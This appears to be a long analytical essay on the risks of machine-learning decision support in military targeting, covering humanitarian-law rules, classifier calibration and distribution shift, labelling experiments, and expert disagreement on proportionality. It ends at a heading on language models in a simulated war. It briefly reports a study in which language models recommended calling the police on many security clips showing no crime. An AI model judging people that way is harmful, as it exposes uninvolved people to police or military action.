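# Learning normative judgements from data: the risks of unreliable machine learning outputs in military targeting

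## What the law of targeting asks, and how a classifier learns

Several armed forces now use machine learning to help decide what to attack. Machine-learning software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In targeting, it picks out vehicles in drone video, scores people by how closely their records resemble those of known fighters, and helps to sort intelligence into lists of possible targets. Militaries call much of this software decision-support systems, which recommend or rank targets while a person makes the formal decision. That person must apply international humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a war may fight. Concluding that this law permits an attack on a certain person or building is a normative judgement, meaning a judgement that something satisfies or breaks a rule, not a statement of fact.

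An analyst is watching a two-storey building in drone footage, and the software labels it "military objective, 0.97". The software produces that number by comparing the picture with earlier pictures and the labels people gave them. The number leaves out who is inside and what a strike would do to the neighbours, and it may also leave out whether the fighters who used the building on Monday are still there on Thursday. So although "military objective" is a legal term and 0.97 looks like a probability, the output doesn't show that an attack on the building has a 97% chance of being lawful.

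### The rules on attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports that 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party. Its central definition, that of military objectives, still binds all three states. The reference entry *Definition of military objectives* explains that this definition is also customary law, which binds every state.

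Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only at military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that passes two tests. It must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank passes the first test by its nature, while a school can pass only by its location, purpose or use, usually because fighters are using it, and normally fails again once they leave for good. If there is doubt about whether a house, school or place of worship is in military use, Article 52 requires the parties to presume that it is not.

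For people the rules are harder to apply. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and no treaty defines direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote this body of law, offered a definition in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). On its reading an act counts only if it meets three conditions together:

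- It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The act is designed to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

A villager who phones aiming corrections to a mortar crew probably meets all three criteria for direct participation, while someone who grows the crew's food probably does not. Other acts, such as carrying supplies to a unit in combat, fall in between. The legal essay *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists carrying such supplies, keeping lookout and laying improvised explosives as conduct that can amount to direct participation and is hard to detect.

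A person's protection from attack depends on timing as well as conduct. On the ICRC's reading, a civilian who sometimes fights loses protection during each act, including the preparation and the journey there and back, and regains it afterwards. A member of an organised armed group whose continuous function is to fight may be attacked for as long as he holds that function. So a man who planted a bomb at three in the morning may or may not be protected a few hours later, depending on his role in the group, and a picture of him taken then does not show whether he is. In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat him as one. How much doubt it takes is disputed, and the dispute becomes acute with Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza.

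The Guidance is not legally binding. The ICRC prepared it through five meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, and presents it as the ICRC's own view, not necessarily that of most of the experts. Two competent lawyers can therefore disagree about the same conduct without either getting the facts wrong.

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The ICRC's casebook first considers whether the weapon and tactics are lawful, then whether the target is, and then how the attack may affect everyone else. On this last question, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Article 57 adds precautions. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, choose means that limit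 civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

### Facts, predictions and evaluations

The targeting rules combine questions of fact, prediction and evaluation. A question of fact has an answer at the moment of attack, even if nobody on the attacking side knows it. A prediction concerns what will happen next. An evaluation applies a standard such as "excessive", and two officers who agree on every fact and prediction can still disagree about whether it is met.

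| Rule | Fact | Prediction | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military objective | What the object is and who is using it | What use the enemy will make of it; what the attacker would gain by destroying it | Whether the contribution is "effective" and the advantage "definite" |
| Direct participation | What the person is doing | What harm the act is likely to cause | Whether the causal link is "direct" |
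| Proportionality | Who lives or works nearby | How much civilian harm the strike will do, and what advantage it will bring | Whether the harm would be "excessive" |
| Verification | What the attacker has checked | What more surveillance would turn up | Whether more checking was "feasible" |

The right-hand column matters more for some targets than for others. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human action, against the charge that they cannot distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. It argues that in a war between regular armies, distinction is often just recognising objects such as tanks, fighter jets and ammunition depots. That is convincing for tanks, because lawyers have already settled that enemy tanks are military objectives, and the software only has to determine whether an object is an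 enemy tank. The essay concedes that the task is much harder, for humans as well as machines, where fighters wear no uniform, and it recommends holding fire on people of uncertain status until they act.

The case for using a classifier is less convincing when a building is military only because of what people do in it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that identifying such objectives depends on nuanced, contextual cues that generalised target profiles handle badly, and that a person's status can change rapidly before a strike. The paper does not cover decision-support systems, but these cues are no easier for software to interpret when it passes its output to an analyst.

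One response is to require less of the software. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), which deals with defences against drones, accepts distinction as a valid legal question but argues that developers need not always make it a requirement on the model itself, because such a requirement, taken out of context, can stop useful work. This seems reasonable if the output is labelled accurately. When a classifier reports "drone, 0.97", someone else still has to make the legal judgement. Changing the label to "military objective" attaches the number to an evaluative term, and makes it easy to commit the error that Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of, which is to substitute statistical inference for the qualitative judgements that the law demands.

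### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, which starts from a collection of examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as the pixels of an overhead image of a building, with a label y that someone assigned, either 1 for "military objective" or 0 for "not". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that turns any x into an output between 0 and 1. Engineers write this output as p(y=1|x), or p(y|x) for short, and read it as the probability that the label is 1 given the input.

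Training sets the model's adjustable numbers by reducing a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label in the data. If the labeller wrote 1 and the model's output was 0.97, the loss is 0.03. At an output of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.03 it is 3.5, so the loss is largest when the model gives a high probability to the other label. The computer averages the loss over a batch of examples, shifts every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this many thousands of times.

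Nothing in the procedure consults the law. Only agreement with the labels lowers the loss, and a short calculation shows where that leads. Take 1,000 training pictures that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose that labellers marked 970 of them as military objectives. If the model gives them all the same output p, the average loss is

L(p) = −0.97 ln p − 0.03 ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −0.97/p + 0.03/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.97. The loss is therefore lowest when the output equals the share of similar pictures that the labellers marked 1. When training has gone well, an output of 0.97 means that the labellers marked 97% of similar pictures as 1.

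Suppose that the labellers marked every building with armed men at the gate as a military objective, and that investigators later visit the sites and find that 300 of the 970 were homes and shops with private guards. At most 70% of the 1,000 buildings can then have been military objectives, even if all 30 that the labellers passed over were military. The output is still 0.97, because the training procedure cannot distinguish a consistent labelling error from a real pattern. More pictures from the same labellers would only reinforce that output. Random errors would have pulled it towards 0.5, and the lower score would at least have been a sign of trouble.

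Real images are never identical, so the model classifies buildings as similar when they share features that helped to lower the loss in training. Those features may be the guards, the aerials on the roof or the colour of the soil. A high p(y|x) therefore means that image x resembles past examples labelled y in those features. The labels also depend on whether people were asked a descriptive question ("are armed men present?") or a normative one ("may this building lawfully be attacked?"), because they do not always answer the two in the same way.

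Testing has the same problem. Developers usually hold back part of the labelled data, run the finished model on it and count how often its outputs match the labels, which they treat as ground truth, or the correct answers. This is mostly harmless for pictures of tanks, because anyone can check a label against the tank. But there is no agreed set of correct answers about which targets are lawful. The evidence is often secret, the party that attacked has usually supplied the verdict, and lawyers may disagree about the standard. A model reported as 95% accurate has therefore agreed with its own side's labellers in 95% of the test cases.

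### Calibration and thresholds

Even as a forecast of labels, an output of 0.97 is reliable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Of all the outputs given at 90%, for example, 90% should be right. The table shows results for an invented model in two cities, with 200 objects at each output level. "Right" here means only that the object carries the label "military objective".

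| Output | Right in the first city | Right in the second city |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 84 of 200 (42%) |
| 0.80 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| 0.97 | 194 of 200 (97%) | 142 of 200 (71%) |

In the first city the model is perfectly calibrated. In the second it is badly overconfident, though the screen looks the same in both.

Calibration is measured across a group of objects, so a model can be well calibrated overall but unreliable for some kinds of object. Of the 200 objects scored 0.97 in the first city, 180 might be vehicle parks, all classified correctly, and 20 might be private houses, 14 of them classified correctly. A score of 0.97 would then be right for only 70% of the houses. Calibration also does not make a model useful. If 30% of all objects in a city are military, a model that outputs 0.30 for every object is perfectly calibrated but gives an analyst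 no information about any particular building.

Someone also has to turn the probability into a yes or a no, usually by setting a threshold, a score above which the system treats a case as positive. *Problems with Probability* (Casey and Niblett, 2025) examines the same step in civil courts, where a judge must turn a predicted outcome into a ruling. It finds that every method has drawbacks and there is no obviously correct one. In targeting, a low threshold wrongly marks more people or objects as lawful targets (false positives), while a high one misses more real targets. Whoever sets the threshold makes a value judgement about how many false positives to accept in order to miss fewer real targets, and makes it once, for thousands of people, before seeing any of them.

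### When conditions change

The second city in the table illustrates distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. Distribution shift takes at least three forms, and all of them can affect a targeting system at once.

A model's inputs can change after training. A model that learned to find armoured vehicles in summer desert footage may be used over a snow-covered town, where engines are warm against cold ground and tarpaulins cover the vehicles' outlines. What counts as a tank has not changed, but the model has learned from few images like those it now receives. Some drops in performance of this kind were measured in the American programme Project Maven. The enemy can also cause the shift on purpose. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI points out that opponents may try to deceive these systems or tamper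 with their data.

The class frequencies can change even when nothing else does. Suppose that half of the buildings in the training data were military objectives, but that in the town under surveillance only one in 50 is. An output of 0.97 corresponds to odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1, but those odds are based on the even split in the training data. In the town the starting odds are 1 to 49, so the odds for a building marked 0.97 are 32 × 1/49, or about 0.66 to 1, which is a probability of 40%. Six in ten of the buildings marked 0.97 are therefore civilian, even though the pictures are as clear as before and the labellers made no mistakes. Engineers can correct for this if they know the new frequency, but in a war they seldom do.

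The same input x can also come to require a different label y. A walled compound with trucks outside may be a headquarters in March and a clinic in June. A pickup carrying armed men may belong to a militia in one war and to villagers guarding their cattle in another. Human Rights Watch similarly warns that test data from one conflict may be the wrong basis for judging a system in the next. This form of shift is the hardest to repair, because better cameras do not help and the law itself produces it. The law protects people except "for such time as" they take part in hostilities, so the correct label for the same person can change within a few hours.

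A plain classifier gives no warning in any of these situations. It always outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a building unlike any in the training data can still score 0.97 unless the developers add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes the strongest legal argument for tolerating known errors. It imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilian staff, and assumes that proportionality would allow up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone with object recognition would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The essay concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must choose it over the bomb. One objection is that the drone singles those civilians out, whereas the bomb kills them for being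 near a target. The essay answers that the attack is the commander's act, and that the commander directs it at the command centre. Lawyers can dispute that reply, but the comparison is weaker in assuming that the commander knows the figure "three to five" beforehand. That figure would come from tests, and would hold only if the people and objects in the building were like those in the tests.

### Four kinds of system

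Public discussion often fails to distinguish between systems that learn different things and systems that don't learn at all. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, includes several of these systems in one fictional strike. It is a convenient guide, although it argues against the technology.

In object recognition, x is an image and y is a category such as "truck". In the story, the model labels four people loading boxes as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait. This output is a description that people can, at least in principle, check against the world. The model does not make the legal inference from "male of military age" to "fighter", which is a poor inference.

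Systems that score people take a record of each person's calls, contacts, movements and posts as x. The label is whether the person belongs to an armed group, according to whoever compiled the training list. In Airwars' story, a man called Christo scores seven out of ten, and the system classes everyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing army. Part of his score comes from his contacts, since about 20% of his Instagram followers belong to that army, which might be true of many people in a garrison town. The label also differs slightly from the legal test, which in a conflict with an armed group, on the ICRC's reading, is whether the person's continuous function is to fight.

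A target database need not involve a learned model. It stores locations, categories and dates that people or other software entered, and it typically fails when an entry is not updated after the place has changed. Calibration cannot fix this, because the entry has no probability to calibrate.

Language models learn to continue text. Militaries use them to translate intercepted messages, summarise intelligence and answer questions about it. Human Rights Watch cites reports that in the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used Palantir's command platform, the Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. If a language model writes that a building is "97% likely" to be a military objective, that figure is part of the generated text, not the p(y|x) of a classifier trained on labelled targets.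 Calibration measured on such a classifier therefore does not apply to the figure.

In practice, one system's output becomes another's input. In Airwars' story, algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag a disused community centre. The military then tracks every phone that enters the site. One of those phones sends a text message, and its automatic translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The phrase triggers an emergency protocol that leaves three minutes to review the evidence behind Christo's score.

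## An experiment with fictional rules: labelling facts and labelling violations

A developer who wants a model to recognise rule violations can have annotators judge each example against the rule, or have them record facts and let code apply the rule. Recording facts is usually cheaper and looks more objective. If the rule depends only on those facts, both methods should produce the same labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this with four invented rules in *Judging facts, judging norms*, and found that the answers of people who only recorded facts led to more violation labels than those of people who judged violations directly.

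### Four invented codes

The team based its codes on real dress codes, school meal policies, apartment pet rules and forum guidelines. Each code lists three features, and an object breaks the code if it has any of them.

| Code | Features that break it | Average gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or a short skirt | About 10 points |
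| Meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
| Pets | A dog that is large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking | About 20 points |
| Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

Some of the features are vague, such as whether a dog is large, but none requires specialist knowledge or a guess at what someone intends. The team wanted features that a model might plausibly learn to detect. The features that matter in targeting law are harder to detect.

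For each code, the team collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each one in each condition. In the descriptive condition, a participant looked at a photograph of a dog and answered three yes-or-no questions about its size, grooming and manner, without knowing that a pet code existed. A single yes counted as a violation under the if-then rule. In the normative condition, a participant read the code, said whether the dog broke it, and then ticked the features that justified the answer. Nobody could work in both conditions for the same code. The 3,373 participants took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

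For each object, the team then compared the share of labellers in each group whose answers amounted to a violation. The table gives the average size of the difference, regardless of which group's share was higher. The differences were mostly in the same direction, with the descriptive group producing more violations under all four codes, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments.

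These averages include many easy cases, such as a man in a suit, on which hardly anyone disagrees. When the team tested each object separately, the two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with the other two codes in between. Among contested objects, where at least a fifth of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest, the figure for meals rose to 63%, the highest of the four codes. The team had picked objects in which at least one feature was arguably present, so a random sample of meals would probably show fewer differences. But each test compared only 20 people per group, so it could detect only large differences.

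### Ruling out simpler explanations

A third condition tested whether the normative group's labels differed only because that group knew more about the situation. Bare shoulders, for instance, may count as "high skin exposure" in an office but not at a party. Participants in this condition answered the factual questions after learning the setting (such as clothes for an office or school) but not the rule. Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones under every code. For meals and pets, the added context made no significant difference to the factual labels.

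Vagueness alone cannot explain the gap either. If people disagreed only about what "large" means, both groups should have disagreed in the same proportions.

A third possible explanation is that errors accumulate, because any one of three ticks triggers a violation. If labellers wrongly tick each absent feature 10% of the time, independently, about 27% (1 − 0.9³) of objects with none of the three features will count as violations. This may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the descriptive group also ticked the individual box more often for 11 of the 12 features.

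Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Labellers may weigh false positives more heavily when they give verdicts because a mistaken verdict, unlike a mistaken factual label, may harm someone. The experiment did not test this explanation, as Balagopalan acknowledged in Zewe's MIT News article, *AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* (2023). The explanation is plausible, though slightly odd for school lunches, since no verdict in the experiment had consequences for anybody.

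If the explanation is right, the gap may run the other way in war. An analyst who fears missing a man on his way to plant a bomb has a reason to err towards "target". Language models have already shown a gap in this harsher direction. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, showed three models 928 clips from home security cameras and asked either whether a crime was happening or whether someone should call the police. Google's Gemini 1.0 never answered yes to the question about crime, but recommended calling the police for about 45% of the clips, including 38.5% of those in which human annotators had seen no crime. Those models are now old, and the comparison is looser, because people can sensibly call the police about something that is not a crime. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a normative question always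 gets a milder answer than a factual one.

### What the models learned

To test whether the gap persists after training, Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on the descriptive labels and another on the normative labels, using standard neural networks for images and text. They kept the 20 answers for each training object separate instead of reducing them to one verdict. They then tested both sets of models on new objects with normative labels.

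The models trained on facts were less accurate under all four codes and wrongly reported violations more often. On average, training on facts reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise (errors in the training labels) or removing 50 to 95% of the data. For the comments, switching to a larger language model recovered about 2 points of accuracy, while training the smaller one on normative labels recovered about 5.5. The results for comments were noisy, so this comparison is only suggestive.

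The test treats the normative group's answers as ground truth, so the models trained on that group's labels had an advantage. The result shows that the difference between the two questions carries over into the models and is large by the standards of the field, but not that the lenient labellers applied the codes correctly. A developer who tested only against factual labels would miss the difference, because the excess violations would count as correct answers.

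### A targeting version

Nobody is known to have run this experiment with military labels, so applying it to targeting means inferring from results about dogs and school lunches. Suppose 20 annotators look at a drone image of a man walking behind a known fighter with something long on his shoulder. They tick "carries an object", "near a fighter" and "male adult", and a program marks anyone with all three ticks as "may be attacked". Sixteen annotators tick every box, and the other four are unsure about the man's age or whether 30 metres counts as near.

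Another 20 annotators receive the same three-part rule and judge whether it permits an attack on the man. If the gap is 20 percentage points, as it was for meals and pets, 12 say yes. A model trained on the first group's labels for many such images would output about 0.80, and one trained on the second group's labels about 0.60. With a threshold of 0.75, only the first model flags the man. These numbers are invented, and the real codes required any one feature instead of all three, so the true gap could be smaller or reversed.

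The experiment was designed to exclude a worse problem, which is that the features may not cover the whole rule. The three features were the whole rule in the pet code, but in the targeting example every feature may be labelled correctly and the man may still be a farmer with a spade, because the features leave out most of the legal test for direct participation. Annotators who judged violations would also be applying the wrong rule, though more hesitantly.

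*Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis on how the law of war applies to developing targeting software, considers a similar system. It would search city camera footage for members of armed groups, using features such as movement patterns and openly carried firearms. Afina stresses that such features must be interpreted in their wider context. The law defines civilians as everyone who is not a lawful target, so Afina argues that developers must build such software to treat everyone as protected unless it identifies a lawful target with the highest attainable confidence.

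A high threshold protects civilians only to the extent that the labels are accurate. If nearly all annotators tick all three boxes for farmers with spades, those farmers will clear even a high threshold. So the presumption of civilian status also has to apply during labelling, when annotators can still answer "I can't tell what he is carrying".

### Should the facts come first?

One could argue that the factual method is fairer. People who deliver verdicts directly may be lenient to those they like and harsh to those they don't, while people using a checklist answer the same questions about everyone, and a reviewer can check each answer. Developers still find this attractive. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of models that moderate images and text online, breaks platform policies into small rules and records which ones each case activates, so errors about how the rules fit together can be distinguished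 from errors in applying them. A targeting system with such a record would be easier to investigate after a bad strike than one that stored only a verdict.

Balagopalan and colleagues answer that prejudice is unlikely to have caused their gap, since the gap appeared for meals and dogs, and that factual data can be biased too. They also consider it an open question whether judges should settle the facts before reaching a verdict. Juries do not usually report factual findings before their verdict, and the justices of the US Supreme Court vote before assigning someone to write the reasons. These examples show that the practice is common, but not necessarily that it is sound.

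In a smaller check within the same study, the team varied whether participants gave their verdict before or after assessing the facts, and found no significant difference in the verdicts. This suggests that the order matters less than whether people know what their answers are for. A checklist might therefore keep its advantages if annotators knew the rule behind it and still gave their own verdict at the end, which would reconcile the two positions.

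It is unclear how far these findings apply to trained analysts. The participants were online workers in the United States and Canada applying one-sentence rules. The team told Zewe that it wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers, but neither that study nor a direct replication appears to have followed.

The most closely related follow-up studies changed how the labelling task was presented but asked the same question. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 people label 3,000 tweets using five screen layouts. The share of answers marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the layouts, and the layout also affected the models trained on the labels. Unlike in the experiment with codes, models did no better when the test labels came from the same layout as the training labels. A likely reason is that a new layout shifts people's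 answers to the same question, whereas asking them to judge a violation instead of a fact changes the question.

Replacing the human annotators with language models does not remove the problem. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same tweets to seven language models under 12 task designs. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. The models' stated confidence predicted whether they would repeat an answer better than it predicted whether people agreed with it.

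### Keeping the disagreement

Developers commonly reduce several answers to one label by majority vote. In the targeting example, 12 votes out of 20 and 20 out of 20 would both become "may be attacked", and the model would never learn that the first case was close.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of such disagreement: poor task design or careless work, ambiguous material, and differences in the annotators' perspectives. Clearer instructions help with the first, and a sharper image may help with the second. Neither will settle the disputes among military and legal experts about what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities.

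A series of competitions on learning from disagreement tests two alternatives to the majority vote. In the 2025 round, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025) asked entrants to predict either how answers would divide among the annotators (a soft label) or what each annotator would answer. In one example, four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4, so the average, 1.25, matches none of their ratings. *Beyond Majority Voting* takes an approach between modelling the whole group and modelling each individual, by modelling groups of annotators who tend to agree.

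For targeting, a soft label of 0.60 would at least record that eight of the 20 people objected. A commander might treat their objections as a sign of doubt, and the law protects civilians in cases of doubt. But the commander could not tell from the number alone whether the eight had seen something that the others missed. The soft label also does not help if the labellers all come from one side and share its assumptions. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends that the designers of the labelling decide explicitly how much disagreement to accept and record their reasons for discarding any data. For a targeting model, that decision is partly legal, because it determines whose doubts reach the commander.

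Using language models as labellers could hide the disagreement again. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compares how people and language models judge cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict. The models' answers varied significantly less than the people's.

Data about armed conflict can contain inconsistent labels. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, had a language model sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. The model agreed with the reference labels on only 46% of the reports they classed as government attacks on civilians, and it classed another 24% as attacks on armed non-state groups. When the researchers read a sample of the errors, they found near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses or hideouts, some labelled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on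 armed groups. They did not change the written instructions for that category because the problem lay in the reference labels. The inconsistency concerned who was attacked, a factual question that is easier to label than whether the attack was lawful. Loose terms such as "operative", which matters in the case of Lavender, leave more room for inconsistent labels.

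## Experts and language models asked to judge attacks

A developer could describe a few thousand attacks to military officers and scholars of the law of war, ask whether each attack was lawful, and use their verdicts as the ground truth for training or testing a model. This works only if the experts mostly agree. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree about proportionality, the rule that forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

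### How many deaths experts would accept

The team surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small airbase. Participants who considered the target legitimate could permit the attack only if it put no civilian life at risk, permit it whatever the number of deaths, permit it up to a number they specified, or reply that they had no reasoned answer.

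The experts clearly understood the rule. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019), which summarises the study, reports that officers and academics chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did. They also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, while the public's figures for the two were nearly identical. But the experts' own figures were far apart. These are the results for the headquarters, among those who gave a number:

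| Group | Median number of deaths accepted | Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 450 |
| Officers | 50 | 183 |

At least half of these academics would have accepted no more than 125 deaths, while at least a quarter would have accepted 450 or more. The figure rose by 100 deaths between the 40th and 60th percentiles, so a few extreme answers do not explain the spread. The officers' spread was smaller in absolute terms but about the same relative to their median (3.7 times the median, against 3.6 for the academics).

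Suppose planners expect an attack on this headquarters to kill 100 civilians. A majority vote would label the attack proportionate if taken among the academics who gave a number, but disproportionate if taken among the officers. The developer could reverse the label by hiring a different panel, without changing any facts about the attack.

The panel members' nationality would also matter. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their non-American counterparts and agreed less among themselves. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Daniel Statman describes Israeli officers as far less tolerant of civilian casualties than their international counterparts, but all the other officers in the study were American. Survey answers are also weak evidence of what either army does in war.

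The team also varied details that should make no difference, such as the order of the two targets and whether participants saw a number before answering. Academics were no less susceptible to these details than the public, while officers showed no significant bias. Labels from academics could therefore depend partly on the questionnaire's design, much as the hate-speech labels in the previous section varied with the screen layout.

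### Whether there is an answer to learn

One interpretation of these results is that proportionality has no ground truth. The civilian harm and military advantage a commander has to weigh have no common unit. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the problem in *Study Reveals* as a missing coefficient. If V is the military value of a target and N the number of deaths the law permits, someone has to supply the k in N = k × V. The team had hoped that experts would supply it, but "nobody can actually say what this number should be". On this view, a model trained on expert answers would learn an average of many different values of k, and perhaps none of the experts would defend that average.

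*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the study, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person deciding instead of a rule about outcomes. Some lawyers object to quantification for a related reason, arguing that proportionality is a judgement about a particular situation and that software encourages commanders to reduce it to what the software can count. A policy note from HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, treats this reduction as part of a broader trend that also has causes other than decision-support software.

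An older example is the US military's use of casualty cut-offs to determine who had to approve a strike. Before a strike, US forces estimated how many civilians it would kill, a figure they called the non-combatant casualty value. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two cut-offs, both from legal scholar Gregory McNeal's study of leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a value of 30 meant that the Secretary of Defense or the President had to approve the strike. In Afghanistan in 2008, urban strikes with a value of 35 reportedly needed approval from officials as senior as the Secretary of Defense.

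These cut-offs determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. Killing 29 civilians to destroy one lorry would probably be excessive, while killing 40 to destroy a headquarters might not be. Strike records sorted by a cut-off would still be tempting training data, because each record already includes a number and a decision. A model trained on "approved without referral" would be learning a proxy label, a measurable substitute for the legal judgement, and the correct label would change whenever the Pentagon moved the cut-off. The cut-off also covers only deaths, while the legal rule includes injuries and damage to civilian property. Strikes below the cut-off still require precautions.

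The opposing view is that some answers are unacceptable even though people disagree about the number. Military lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. That standard allows a range of answers and rules out the rest. No reasonable commander would destroy an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry, so a developer could label cases like that and leave the contested ones unlabelled. Some parts of the assessment are also easier than the final weighing. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* on a report by the research institute Chatham House treats causation, foreseeability and the kinds of harm that count as separate questions from when harm is excessive.

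The survey gives a rough idea of how large the clear region is. Because the officers' 25th percentile cannot be above their median of 50, their 75th cannot be above 233. At least three-quarters of the officers who gave a number would therefore reject an attack on the headquarters that they expected to kill 240 civilians. For the academics, by the same reasoning, that level of agreement is certain only above 575 deaths. So most experts would label some cases the same way, but the boundary depends on the panel and on whether three-quarters is enough agreement.

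The survey may exaggerate the disagreement. Participants learned what kind of target it was but not exactly how much its destruction was worth, so two people with the same standard could have imagined different headquarters and given different numbers. A full intelligence file might narrow the spread, but it's hard to believe it would close a gap of several hundred deaths. The answers of the middle fifth of the academics alone spanned 100 deaths.

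The reasonable-commander argument seems right about extreme cases, and that is enough for some kinds of testing. It is less useful to anyone who wants software to advise on proportionality, because commanders least need advice in clear cases.

Amichai Cohen, who directs the Israel Democracy Institute's programme on national security, draws a different lesson in *Study Reveals* from experts' failure to agree on a number. Cohen argues that applying the rule should focus on what a military does before deciding to attack and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. Annotators could answer many questions about that process from records, such as whether anyone checked the building for families that day or whether the planners considered a smaller bomb. The resulting labels would be more reliable, but they would show only whether the attacker was careful, and a careful attacker can still cause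 excessive harm.

### Judging before an attack and judging after it

The right label also depends on when and why someone judges the attack. An officer judges proportionality beforehand, based on the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, while a criminal court applies a narrower test afterwards. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm, and prosecutors must prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

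Casualty counts are poor labels for whether an attack was lawful. Planners might watch a house for two days and expect an attack on it to kill three civilians, only for it to kill forty because families from the next street were sheltering in the cellar. That attack may have been lawful if the planners had no feasible way of discovering the families. A reckless attack might kill nobody and still be unlawful. Court verdicts are also poor labels, because very few attacks reach a court and an acquittal may mean only that the prosecution could not prove what the commander knew.

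A tool for commanders would need labels from people who saw what the planners saw, before anyone knew the result. Those people nearly always work for the side that attacked. Outside lawyers are more independent, but they usually arrive later, with different evidence and knowing the outcome. De Wijze and colleagues treated the timing of the question as something that should not affect the answer. That is correct when the facts are fixed, but the facts available before and after an attack are rarely the same.

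### Language models in a simulated war

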